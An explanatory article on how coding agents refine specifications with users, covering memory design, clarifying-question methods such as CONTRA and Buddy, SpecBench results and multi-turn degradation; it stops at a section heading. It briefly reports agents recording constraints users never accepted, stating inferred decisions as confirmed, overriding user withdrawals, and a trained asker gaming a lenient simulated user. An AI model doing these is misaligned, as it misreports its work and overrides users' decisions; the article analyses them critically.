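# Memory and repeated user feedback in AI agents that refine a specification before writing code

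## What a specification loop is and where memory enters it

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, is a language model that surrounding software runs in a loop, letting it read and edit files, run tests and talk to a user until it finishes a programming task. Many agents start writing code at the first message, but others first draft a specification, a written description of what the program should do and must not do. The user corrects the draft over several rounds, and the agent writes code from the version they settle on. This cycle of drafting and correcting is the specification loop. The language model itself retains nothing between rounds, so how well the finished program follows what the user said along the way depends a good deal on what the surrounding software saves.

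*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes Ark, a very small agent built for teaching and research, with a central loop of 18 lines. On each pass, Ark sends the model a block of text, and the model returns a line of reasoning and one request, such as reading a file or running the tests. Ark carries out the request, adds the result to a list and repeats the loop until the model returns a request to finish. Because the model retains nothing between requests, Ark rebuilds the whole input each time from the task description, a file of project instructions, a short note of which files and searches the agent has already been through, and the full results of the four most recent steps. If the agent read a file five steps ago, the input includes only the file's name. The list disappears when the run ends, so the next run starts with an empty one.

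The software around the model that does all this is called the scaffold. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds and found seven strategies for shortening a history that has grown too long. Two agents built on the same model can therefore retain quite different information.

Everything the scaffold sends the model must fit in the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* gives a maximum of one million tokens and warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows. So the model may not act on a sentence near the beginning of a conversation, even if the whole conversation fits in the window.

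### Why agree on a text before writing code

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives an example of the problem that a specification addresses. A user asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one program keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Another removes every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. Both programs run without error and fit the request. Lahiri calls the difference between what the user means and what the program does the "intent gap".

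Larger requests leave more decisions to the agent. According to GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), a model asked only to add photo sharing to an app may have to fill in thousands of unstated details. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) settles much of the same request in four sentences: users may upload JPEG or PNG files up to 10 MB, the photos go to a named storage service, only the uploader can delete them, and the app shrinks large images on upload. A user can object to any of these decisions in seconds. Finding them in finished code takes far longer, and a user who does not program cannot do it.

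The argument for treating the specification as a point of human oversight is that people can still read a page of prose properly, whereas models now produce code faster than people can review it, as Lahiri notes. In *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe developers moving from writing code to defining tasks, supervising and reviewing the result. The best evidence on whether people read specifications properly comes from Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 21 practitioners, analysed Reddit discussions and examined 266 active code repositories for *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*. They argue that handing the review of a specification to another agent removes "the one point where a person decides what the system should do".

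Their findings suggest that many users have already given up that point. Most interviewees who used specification tools, rather than building them, read specifications only in part or passed the review to other agents. In the repositories, bots wrote 68.5% of the inline comments on specification files, although some human review may have happened elsewhere. Length is part of the problem. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025) asked Kiro, Amazon's specification tool, to fix a small bug and received four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. After also trying GitHub's tool, she wrote that she would rather review code than all the documents it produced. One team in the Reddit material also found that working from specifications used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long.

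Even careful reading gives the user limited protection. A machine cannot directly check code against a specification written in ordinary prose, and Lahiri points out that only the user can say whether the specification is correct. Piskala warns that if the text is wrong, the code will faithfully implement the wrong thing. The case for oversight is strongest when the document is short and the user has a reason to read all of it.

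### Definition and origins

The practice is now called spec-driven development. Böckeler defines it as writing a specification before writing code with AI, then using the specification as the source of truth for both the person and the agent. She distinguishes three levels of commitment to the specification. Under "spec-first", which is all a specification loop requires, the specification guides the current task and the team may discard it afterwards. Under "spec-anchored", the team keeps it and updates it as the feature changes. Under "spec-as-source", people edit only the specification, never the code.

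The idea of writing a specification before the code is much older than AI agents. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with finding out and writing down what a system must do, has held for about five decades that the specification should come first. Frederick Brooks, in a passage quoted in Tyner Blain's *Software Silver Bullet* (2006), called "deciding precisely what to build" the hardest single part of building software. The practice never became universal, because specifications took a lot of work to write, went stale as the system changed and were hard to trace to the code. Test-driven development preserved a version of it by having programmers write the test before the code. Amazon released a preview of Kiro, an agent-based tool, on 14 July 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro* (2025). Amazon's own announcement justified Kiro partly on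 the grounds that the decisions a user makes while guiding an agent otherwise go undocumented. GitHub followed with Spec Kit in September. By July 2026 Agarwal and colleagues could collect 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public repositories, 92% of them dating from that year, though a single app-generating account was responsible for nearly 14,000 of the repositories. They attribute the revival to agents now reading the specifications. An agent takes in plain language directly and can draft the document in minutes, so writing one may no longer take as much work as it did.

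### The loop, with an example

Take an invented case. An office manager asks an agent for a script that tidies a shared folder, and five rounds follow.

| Round | What the user asks for | Constraints in force afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A script that clears out files nobody has touched for 90 days | 90 days |
| 2 | "Archive, never delete" (the first draft deleted them) | 90 days; archive, never delete |
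| 3 | "Skip the legal folder" | 90 days; archive, never delete; skip legal |
| 4 | A threshold of 60 days, since 90 is too long | 60 days; archive, never delete; skip legal |
| 5 | "Show me the list first" | 60 days; archive, never delete; skip legal; list before moving anything |

Write $u_t$ for the user's message in round $t$, $S_t$ for the specification as it stands when that message arrives, and $M_t$ for whatever the agent has in memory at that moment. Each round then has two steps. The agent revises the specification, and afterwards it updates its memory:

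$$S_{t+1} = R(S_t, M_t, u_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = W(M_t, u_t, S_{t+1})$$

$R$ is usually one or more calls to the language model. $W$ may be another call, or a plain rule in the scaffold such as "append the message to the transcript". $W$ runs after $R$ so that the agent can record both the message and what it did with it. $S_1$ is empty, and so is $M_1$ unless something is kept from earlier sessions. When the user approves version $S_T$, the agent generates the code from it. In the example, $T$ is 6, one more than the number of messages.

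*A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zhang, Bo and colleagues, 2024) divides memory operations more finely into writing, management (merging, summarising, forgetting) and reading. In the notation above, $W$ covers writing and management. Reading happens inside $R$, when the scaffold selects which parts of $M_t$ to give the model.

In these equations, each user message enters the loop once. "Skip the legal folder" is $u_3$, so by round 5 it can affect the specification only through what $R$ wrote into the draft in round 3 or what $W$ put into memory. If $W$ keeps the full transcript, the sentence can still be found there. If $W$ keeps nothing, a requirement lasts only if it survives every rewrite of the draft. As an illustration, if a line had a 98% chance of surviving each rewrite, independently of the others, it would have about a two-in-three chance of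 surviving 20 rewrites.

A standard for judging the result also needs a definition. Let $C_{1:t}$ be the constraints in force after message $t$, with $A_t$ for those the message adds and $D_t$ for those it withdraws:

$$C_{1:t} = (C_{1:t-1} \setminus D_t) \cup A_t$$

The set starts empty. A replacement is a withdrawal plus an addition, so in round 4 the user withdraws 90 days and adds 60. If the legal department later moved to its own drive, the user could withdraw the exemption without replacing it. $C_{1:t}$ therefore contains only what the user has added and not withdrawn, rather than everything the user has said. An agent that remembers both "90 days" and "60 days" but not which came later cannot write the script, because it does not know which period applies.

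$C_{1:t}$ is the set of constraints the user has accepted, and no component of the agent holds it automatically. Her messages leave some of it ambiguous. "Show me the list first" could mean that the agent should show her a list once, now, or that the script should show one every time it runs. We assume here that she means every time. Constraints that the agent proposes belong in the set only once she accepts them, and it is unclear whether silence counts as acceptance, especially if the user has only skimmed the draft.

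### Three places to keep a requirement

The simplest place for memory is the conversation. The scaffold resends all the earlier messages with each request, so it doesn't have to select which ones to keep. The drawback is that "every window token is reprocessed on every step", as *Memory in the Loop* (2026) puts it. If a conversation grows by 2,000 tokens a step, it is 200,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the model has processed about 10 million in total. Providers can reuse earlier computation on the unchanged beginning of a text, which reduces the bill within a session, but *Agent Memory* (2026) reports that such reuse breaks down across sessions. Recall also falls as the history grows, as Anthropic describes. Eventually the history fills the window, and the scaffold has to drop old text or replace it with a summary (compaction).

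Memory can also be kept in files. One is the specification, which works as memory whether or not anyone thinks of it that way. Others are instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which hold standing rules for a whole project. According to *Memorix* (2026), scaffolds insert instruction files in full before the loop starts, whereas an ordinary file in the workspace enters the context only when the agent opens it. Each line in an instruction file therefore takes up room in every session, including the many to which it is irrelevant, while a specification takes up none until the agent reads it, which may never happen. People have to keep both kinds of file current, but the user can read them and delete what is wrong.

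Files on disk also outlast a session, but some agents have a separate store built for that purpose. In the usual design, which Dong and colleagues describe, the software converts each stored item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and later fetches the items most similar to the task at hand. A larger context window does not replace this store. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a window lacks storage across sessions, selective retrieval from months of history, and controls over deletion and access. *Agent Memory* finds that systems which compress history into separate facts send much shorter prompts later but use orders of magnitude more model processing to build the memory. Similarity is also an imperfect guide to relevance. If the office manager asks next month for a way to free up space on the design team's drive, "archive, never delete" surely applies,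 yet a search could rank a dozen notes about disk space above it. A user is also less likely to look through the store than through a document she has just approved.

### Four ways the loop fails

These failures can look alike to the user, since in each case the program does something she did not want. But they come from different steps of the loop and need different fixes.

The agent may never capture a constraint. In round 5 it reads "show me the list first" as a one-off request, prints a list in the chat and leaves the specification unchanged. The user sees the list and approves, but the script then runs every Sunday night without showing anyone a list. Her words may still be in the transcript, but they were never recorded as a requirement in the draft or any stored note. People cause the same failure when they bypass the specification loop. A practitioner whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed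 said that an urgent fix to a live system leaves no time for the specification process, so the program's intended behaviour changes but the document does not. Their example of the resulting "spec decay" is a specification that still says a login session expires after 30 minutes, although a later change raised the intended limit to 60.

A constraint can also be lost after it enters the specification. In round 4, the agent rewrites the whole document to change 90 days to 60, and the exemption for the legal folder, which was in $S_4$, is missing from $S_5$. The user checks only the number she asked about, finds it correct and moves on, and the script archives the contracts. Comparing the two versions would immediately reveal this loss, though it could not reveal a requirement that was never in the specification.

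The code can be wrong even when memory works. Suppose the approved text is "archive, never delete", and the script moves old files into a single archive folder. Two of the files are named budget.xlsx, so the second overwrites the first. Agarwal and colleagues call this kind of departure from the specification "implementation drift". Böckeler saw a variant in which the agent's own planning notes described classes (units of code) that already existed in the project. The agent mistook the descriptions for new requirements and built the classes again. A bigger memory would not have helped in either case, because the agent had the text but did not act on it correctly.

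In the last failure, by contrast, the agent stores a constraint that the user never accepted. When it adds the legal exemption to the draft in round 3, the agent also adds its own line saying that the script will skip files over 1 GB because they are slow to move. The user's next message mentions only the 60 days. The memory step treats her silence about large files as consent and stores a note that she wants them left in place, so the item is in $M_6$ but not in $C_{1:5}$. A month later, she asks for a similar script for the video team, whose disk is full. The agent retrieves the note and skips the large files that filled the disk. She is unlikely to trace the cause, because she never expressed the preference.

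## Asking the user questions before the specification is written

In her first message, the office manager asked for a script that clears out files nobody has touched for 90 days. She didn't say whether opening a file counts as touching it, whether "clears out" means deleting, or which folders are off limits. She settled some of this later by correcting drafts in which the agent had guessed wrong. The agent could have asked her before it wrote anything. But every question takes her time, so the agent has to find the gaps, decide which ones are worth asking about, and recognise when to start writing.

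### Finding the gaps

Even a short request can leave many decisions open. In an example from *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a developer asks an agent to "add Brotli decoding support" (Brotli is a compression format). A review of the finished code found five decisions for the developer to check, including whether the change should also enable other formats. Across 40 small code changes, a second model's independent review found 116 decisions that the coding agent's own report had left out.

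Telling a model to ask when it is unsure isn't enough to make it ask useful questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), prompted models either asked for clarification on every query or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information. Even advanced models asked few useful questions on *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a test built from ambiguous programming tasks. Models that reason at length before replying wrote better code from complete requirements, but they were not reliably better at asking questions.

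Another approach is to have the model write several programs from the same request and compare them. ClarifyGPT, an early system from 2023, runs the programs on the same inputs and asks the user about the points where their outputs differ. But outputs can also differ because one program has a bug, and then the user has to answer a pointless question.

In CONTRA, the method Fang and colleagues propose, a model first lists candidate questions over several rounds, until two rounds in a row add nothing new, and writes two plausible answers to each. It then discards questions that don't affect what the program must do and questions the request already answers. To discard a question as already answered, it must cite the text that answers it. For each remaining question, the model writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, and software runs all six on at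 least seven shared inputs. CONTRA keeps the question if, on some input, at least two programs in one group agree on an output and at least two in the other group agree on a different one. Because of this rule, a difference caused by a single buggy program isn't enough to keep a question.

In the office manager's case, the question "does opening a file count as touching it?" would pass. If someone opened a contract yesterday but last edited it in the spring, scripts that check the editing date would remove it, while scripts that check the opening date would keep it.

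Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA on 419 ambiguous tasks and 80 complete ones from ClarifyCodeBench, which some of them had built. Each method could ask at most five questions per task. On average across four models, CONTRA asked 38% of the questions that the benchmark lists as necessary, and 45% of the questions it asked were on that list. The corresponding figures were 19% and 42% for plain prompting, and 28% and 17% for ClarifyGPT. In a separate comparison on one smaller model, CONTRA asked 21% of the necessary questions and Claude Code asked 6%.

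So the best method still missed most of what it should have asked. Better questions also made little difference to the code. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% of the final programs passed their tests after CONTRA's questions, against 62.5% after plain prompting. This may be because models often guess missing details correctly, at least on small programming exercises that have a usual interpretation.

### Choosing the most informative question

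An agent with more questions than the user will tolerate needs to rank them. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) treat each question as an experiment. Many programs are compatible with the request, and each answer rules some out. The best question is the one expected to remove the most uncertainty about which program the user wants.

Suppose the agent has written $N$ programs that all fit the request and treats them as equally likely. Its uncertainty is then $\log_2 N$ bits. If $n_a$ of the programs go with answer $a$ to question $q$, that answer leaves $\log_2 n_a$ bits. The expected information gain is the uncertainty before the question minus the average uncertainty after it:

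$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

Suppose the agent writes eight scripts from the office manager's first message, which makes the starting uncertainty 3 bits. Four of them count opening a file as touching it, and four count only edits. Either answer to a question about this leaves four scripts, so the gain is $3 - 2 = 1$ bit. Only one of the eight scripts also removes the folders it has emptied. Asking about empty folders gains $3 - \tfrac{7}{8}\log_2 7 \approx 0.54$ bits, since the likely answer rules out just one script. The agent should therefore first ask whether opening a file counts as touching it.

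For yes-or-no questions, an even split is always best. Questions with more possible answers can gain more. For example, one that sorted the eight scripts into four pairs would gain 2 bits. The agent could gain the full 3 bits by showing her all eight scripts and asking which she wants, but she would have to read them all. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for the effort of answering from each question's score.

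One agent samples candidate programs and candidate questions, then determines which answer each program implies for each question. It asks the user the highest-scoring question, adds the reply to the request and repeats the process. In the coding experiments, the questions were test cases, so software could find each program's answer by running it. With the same number of questions, this method produced more accurate code than letting the model pick a question directly. The advantage shrank with more capable models, and the models tested, such as GPT-4o-mini, are now old.

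The method can only detect disagreements that appear in its sample. In the office example, the first draft deleted the files and the user objected. If all eight sampled scripts delete files, the question "delete or archive?" scores zero, even though she cares about it most. Kobalczyk and colleagues ask the model for a diverse sample, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

The formula also doesn't account for how much harm a wrong guess would do. An even split over the name of a log file scores as high as an even split over whether to erase the contracts. *Asking What Matters* (2026) comes closer to measuring importance. It estimates how strongly each category of information is associated with the agent's success across 700 software tasks with missing details.

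Researchers can also train a model to ask informative questions, which avoids sampling programs every time. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question by how much the reply raises the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal. On simulated retail and airline service tasks, this raised the success rate by 3.7% and added 0.3 steps per task on average. The training needed a strict simulated user, a language model that gives information only in response to a specific, relevant question. If the simulated user gave information more freely, the model could earn its reward by asking a vague question and letting the simulated user reveal everything.

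### Deciding when to stop

The cost term suggests that an agent should stop asking and start writing once no remaining question is worth the trouble of answering. Kobalczyk and colleagues set the cost to a constant and leave the choice of when to stop for later research. Most experiments just set a maximum number of questions.

CONTRA can stop before its budget runs out. After each reply, a model checks which remaining questions still need an answer and ends the conversation if none do. In a test with GPT-5-mini, removing this step hurt the results more than removing any other, and the share of questions that were on the benchmark's list fell from 36% to 21%. One reply may often settle several questions, which would explain the drop. If the office manager had said that the script should never delete anything, the agent would have had no reason to ask how long deleted files should stay recoverable.

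*OSFOUNDRY* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different design, in which a specification agent questions the developer until the two agree on the intended behaviour, the boundaries of the task and the constraints the system imposes. It is one of a set of agents for building and changing operating systems, where a developer's request rarely mentions everything that a change will affect. The agent first reads the request and the relevant code, identifies the affected components and looks for missing or conflicting information. It then "grills" the developer with focused questions, and the software pauses until the developer answers. After each answer, the agent returns to the code, where it may find further dependencies to ask about.

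The agent writes the specification only after asking these questions, together with a plan that lists goals, non-goals, the parts of the code it may change and the conditions for success. In one example, about how Linux shares out a limited pool of network labels, the finished plan sets a limit on how many labels one group of programs can take and requires the interface those programs use to stay the same. A developer might easily leave out the second requirement because it seems obvious.

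Because the agent returns to the code between questions, it can ask things it could not have listed at the start. Its stopping condition, a shared interpretation, is harder to trust because Zhang and colleagues give no test for it, and a developer who is tired of questions may agree to an interpretation she hasn't really examined. OSFoundry was 1.8 times as accurate as Codex on 11 Linux bug fixes, but that comparison covers the whole system, so the contribution of the questioning is unknown.

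### How coding agents spend a question budget

SpecBench, from *Turning Intent into Specifications* by Wang, Han and colleagues, tests whether agents can do all of this when the result is a specification rather than a small program. It includes 48 simulated users and 50 software projects, which range from a meal planner to a tool that checks machine-learning models for bias. Each user has a persona that defines their technical experience, priorities, engagement, clarity of purpose and way of working with others. One persona, Maya Chen, runs a small yoga studio, has never written code and worries about monthly fees.

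Each project has a checklist of 80 multiple-choice design questions. Every persona rewrites the project request in their own voice and answers the checklist, and the agent's first task is to predict those answers. The agent receives the request, the checklist and, as its memory, a summary of the persona's past conversation with a coding assistant about other software. It can then ask up to five or ten questions, one per round, each with four options. The least engaged personas reply in at most 40 tokens, so a badly chosen question may reveal almost nothing. Wang and colleagues don't score checklist questions on which the persona has no preference.

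The second task has no checklist. The agent questions the user and writes a specification in nine sections, covering topics such as core features, constraints and what is out of scope. Three language models then play the persona, using her full list of requirements, and score the specification from 1 to 5 on coverage, precision, consistency, insight and readability.

The last column of the table below comes from the writing task, and the other figures come from the checklist task. Buddy is the researchers' own agent.

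| Agent and model | Questions asked, of 10 allowed | Runs that stopped early | Cases more accurate with 10 questions than with none | Specification score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 10.0 | 1% | 80% | 4.24 |
| Cursor CLI (GPT-5.4-mini) | 9.9 | 3% | 78% | 4.19 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 9.2 | 17% | 61% | 3.52 |
| Buddy (Opus 4.6) | 10.0 | 0% | 92% | 4.28 |

Gemini CLI stopped early in 17% of runs, although its instructions allowed this only if it was confident about all 80 answers. Wang and colleagues call it an "overconfident solo developer". They suspect that coding agents are optimised to finish tasks efficiently, which favours acting over asking. But Gemini CLI still asked 9.2 questions on average, so stopping early can't fully explain its weak results. It also gained little from those questions. Asking five questions improved its predictions in only half the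 cases, and in many others its accuracy fell. *The Next Bottleneck for Coding Agents Isn’t Code* (2026), the team's summary of the work, suggests that the agent was better at extracting information from past conversations than at questioning the user.

Claude Code and Cursor CLI did the opposite and kept asking until the budget ran out. This was sensible on the checklist task, since ten questions can't settle 80 decisions. On the writing task, additional questions helped less and less, and in some cases more interaction made the specification worse. Wang and colleagues don't establish why, but an agent may read too much into a reply. For example, a user who chooses the simplest search feature might still want detailed reports, and an agent that concludes she likes everything simple would leave them out.

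Each of the three products ran on a different model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the software from that of the model. Newer models have since replaced all three models. The results are better evidence that a question budget is easy to waste than that one product is better than another.

### Letting simulated users answer first

Buddy tries to take up less of the user's attention by making as many decisions as it can without her. It first turns her past conversations into a profile and a summary of how she tends to work and make decisions. The profile lists facts, soft preferences and hard constraints, each with supporting evidence. For example, Maya Chen's remark that an existing booking service was far too expensive becomes a hard constraint on cost.

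Buddy drafts the whole specification from these records and the request. It also lists roughly 6 to 15 assumptions it had to make and 4 to 10 questions it could not resolve. It then draws up a chart of 8 to 12 design choices on which users might reasonably differ, with exactly four options for each. The chart is a form of morphological analysis, an older technique that splits a problem into dimensions and lists the alternatives for each. For a personal website, one dimension is privacy, and the options are a fully public site, a public site with hidden contact details, a password-protected site or an invitation-only site. Buddy's instructions restrict the chart to features that the request states or clearly implies, so that the questions don't enlarge the project.

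Three simulated users then pick an option for every choice. All three see the conversation summary. One also sees the full profile, another sees the profile with a random fifth of its entries removed, and the third sees no profile. If all three confidently pick the same option, Buddy adopts it without asking the real user. Buddy asks her about the remaining choices, starting with the one it expects to reduce uncertainty most. It then works her replies into a final specification and checks it for missing features, additions nobody requested and contradictions between sections.

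The comparison between Buddy and Claude Code is the fairest because both ran on the same model. Their specifications scored nearly the same (4.28 for Buddy and 4.24 for Claude Code), but Buddy asked significantly fewer questions. On the checklist task, both used their whole budget, and Buddy improved its predictions in more cases. Both results suggest that the filtering helps Buddy choose questions worth asking.

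These scores measure whether the document matches the persona's requirements, not whether the user knows what she has agreed to. If the simulated users settle on a password for the website, she never sees the other three options and may not realise there was a choice. Agreement among the simulated users is also weaker evidence than agreement among three people. They run on the same model and are given the same summary, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. For instance, they may all apply a preference from an old project that doesn't fit the new one.

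The final document makes such mistakes harder to catch. Until the last step, Buddy labels each decision as confirmed by the user, held with high confidence or merely inferred. For the final version, Buddy instructs the model to remove these labels and state high-confidence decisions as definitive. A line that the simulated users chose then looks like one the real user chose. This comes close to building in the failure where an agent records a constraint that the user never accepted. Buddy provides some protection by instructing the model to leave out any inference that could easily go either way. Keeping the labels would still be an easy improvement, because a user who only skims the document would know which lines to read.

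Another instruction lets the user's replies change how a feature works, but tells the model not to use them to remove a feature described in the original request. In the bias-checking project, the request includes continuous monitoring of models in use, but one persona's requirements say to leave it out for now. If that persona said so in a reply, this rule would keep monitoring in the specification. The rule conflicts with another part of the same instructions, which tells the model to treat confirmed answers as absolute. Users should be able to withdraw anything they have asked for, including when they answer a question.

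Wang and colleagues used only simulated users in these experiments with Buddy, and they acknowledge that real users differ. Real users might be glad to answer fewer questions, or they might be annoyed to find decisions in the document that they were never asked about.

### Whether the answers reach the specification

A good question helps only if the agent uses the answer in what it writes next. In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) tested this with Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check a specification written in it. Each of their 189 tasks calls for a precondition, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which defines what must be true of its output. In one task, a function finds the longest beginning shared by two lists. The precondition allows any two lists, and the postcondition must require that the result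 begins both lists and that no longer list does.

In this set-up, one model read the task, asked up to three or up to ten questions and wrote a fuller description in English. A second model answered as the developer. Its instructions contained the reference specification, a working program and the test inputs, but it had to reply in at most three sentences of plain language and address only the question asked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles in every main configuration. Another model then translated the description into Lean. For comparison, the same model also translated the original task directly, with no questions asked.

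| Model writing the Lean | No questions | Up to 3 questions | Up to 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% |

The best configuration, with GPT-5.6 writing the Lean, gained 6.3 percentage points, or 12 tasks. When Sonnet 4.6 filled every role, the score fell by five tasks with the smaller budget and eight with the larger. These differences are uncertain. The 95% interval for the GPT-5.6 gain runs from zero to 12.7 points, and the intervals for all the other configurations include both gains and losses. The conversations were also generated separately for each configuration, so the choice of model to write the Lean may not explain the differences.

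Raising the limit from three questions to ten did not improve the total in any of the four configurations, even though the agent asked an average of about seven questions under the larger limit. With GPT-5.6, the agent solved four more of the harder tasks under the larger limit but four fewer of the easier ones.

The percentages in the table are strict scores, which count a specification as a success only if it compiles as valid Lean and passes checks on its meaning. Allaham and colleagues also report a compile-conditional score, which leaves out specifications that don't compile. With up to three questions, Sonnet 4.6's strict score fell from 60.3% to 57.7%, but its compile-conditional score rose from 70% to 74%. Without questions, 162 of its 189 specifications compiled and 114 of those were correct. With questions, 147 compiled and 109 of those were correct.

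The two percentages describe different sets of tasks, so they don't establish that the questions improved the model's understanding and that its failures came only from writing Lean. If the longer descriptions stopped the hardest specifications from compiling, the second score would rise even if the model understood the tasks no better.

The questions mostly hurt postconditions. When Sonnet 4.6 could ask up to ten questions, 19 fewer of its postconditions passed the soundness check, which requires them to accept no wrong outputs, and 15 fewer passed the completeness check, which requires them to accept all the right ones. Six more of its preconditions passed their completeness check. A precondition is often short, and in the shared-beginning task it is just "true". The postcondition has to define the correct output for every input, so it contains most of the detail from the conversation,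 and one badly translated clause is enough to fail the task. In one task from the GPT-5.6 configuration, the postcondition written without questions defined the output exactly by filtering the input, while the one written after the questions used looser conditions and failed the soundness check.

Some of the gains had little to do with learning what the developer wanted. In the shared-beginning task, the specification written without questions failed no check outright, but the checker returned "unknown" on six checks, which counts as failure. The version written after three questions was worded differently and passed every check.

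The simulated developer's access to the reference answer matters a great deal. One of those three questions was "How many conjuncts should the postcondition have, and what is each one?" (a conjunct is one of several conditions joined by "and"). The reply listed all five conditions from the reference answer in plain English. Allaham and colleagues state that their results don't show how the method would work with human developers, and few developers could answer that question before the specification existed. The office manager couldn't, so if her agent were limited to three questions, it would have wasted one of them.

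## When requirements arrive over several turns

Some requirements will reach an agent late, however well it asks its questions. The office manager didn't mention the legal folder until round 3, perhaps because she hadn't thought of it until she saw a draft. In experiments, models often do much worse when a user spreads an instruction over several messages than when she sends all of it at once. One would expect little difference if the scaffold resends the whole conversation, because the model then has every requirement before it writes the code.

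Laban and Hayashi (2025) measured this loss on a large scale in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* and named it "lost in conversation". Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) presented a revised version under the same title at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

### One instruction, several messages

Laban and colleagues took complete instructions from existing tests and split each one into short pieces, which they call shards. The first shard gives the general aim, and each later one adds a detail. For example, one instruction asks for a database query that finds the names of all stores with more products than the average store. In the split version, the user first asks only for large stores. Later messages explain that size means the number of products, that a large store has more than the average number, and that the query should return only names.

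During a test, GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. It reveals at most one piece per message and picks the piece that best fits the conversation so far. Software scores every complete answer from the model under test, and the conversation ends when an answer is correct or the pieces run out. Only the best answer counts, which favours the split version because the model gets several tries instead of one.

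The table gives the five conditions, with average scores on four tasks for the two models that went through all of them.

| Condition | What the user sends | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | The original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| CONCAT | All the pieces, as a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| SHARDED | At most one piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| RECAP | The same as SHARDED, plus a final message that repeats every piece | 66.5 | 76.6 |
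| SNOWBALL | One new piece per message, together with all the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The main experiment tested 15 models on about 600 instructions in the FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED settings. Across six tasks, the models wrote Python functions, database queries, commands for software tools, answers to maths word problems, captions for tables, and summaries of sets of about twenty documents. Laban and colleagues ran each combination ten times, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

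Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces, and scores fell by an average of 39% in relative terms. The size of the drop varied widely by task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 97.4 to 68.1 on Python functions, but from 97.3 to 43.8 on database queries. Rewording doesn't explain the drop, because CONCAT uses the same pieces and kept 95% of the FULL score. The models also didn't run out of context, since most of the tasks took fewer than 8,000 tokens.

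### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average could mean that a model can no longer solve some tasks at all, or that it solves them only some of the time. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues look at the scores $S$ from repeated runs of one instruction. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of those scores, roughly what the model achieves on a good run. Unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one:

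$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

Laban and Hayashi average aptitude and unreliability over all instructions. They illustrate the difference with a model that attempts ten instructions ten times each and succeeds in 60% of the runs. If it always solves six of the instructions and never solves the other four, aptitude is 60 and unreliability is 0. If it solves nine of them six or seven times each and never solves the tenth, both figures are 90.

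The results were closer to the second case. Aptitude fell by 16% between FULL and SHARDED, while unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same split instruction differed by about 50 points on average. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. Even with the temperature (the randomness in the model's choice of words) set to zero, the gap was still around 30 points.

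The small fall in aptitude is only slightly reassuring, because a model can have high aptitude and still fail most of its runs. On a pass-or-fail task, a model that succeeds in three runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and so does one that succeeds in seven. The office manager sees one run, so the average matters more to her than aptitude.

Even a short conversation can cause the problem. In a smaller test, Laban and colleagues split the same 31 instructions into different numbers of pieces, from two to eight. GPT-4o's gap between good and bad runs was 19 points with the whole instruction in one message, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight.

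### Why an early mistake persists

Laban and colleagues attribute much of the loss to models answering too early. The model guesses the missing details and writes a complete solution. When a later message contradicts a guess, the model tends to patch that solution instead of starting again. In the Python and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model made its first full attempt in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth.

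Models seem to patch their earlier answers. When an instruction was split over several turns, the final answers were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer, perhaps because they still contained code for assumptions the user had since overruled. Models also made less use of the middle of the conversation. In the eighth version of a summary, 20% of the citations referred to documents from the latest message, compared with 8% for documents from the second and third.

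These are correlations, and conversations in which a model answers early may differ in other ways. For instance, some instructions may look complete when they aren't, and those could be harder whatever the model does. The evidence on long replies is a little stronger because Laban and Hayashi compared runs of the same instruction on the same model. Runs with shorter replies scored higher on five of the six tasks.

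They also found that splitting did no harm in translation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document about as well when they received it two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once. New sentences rarely make the earlier translations wrong. By contrast, "archive, never delete" changes what the office manager's script does to every file, so a model that has already written a script that deletes files has much more to undo.

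### Repeating what the user has said

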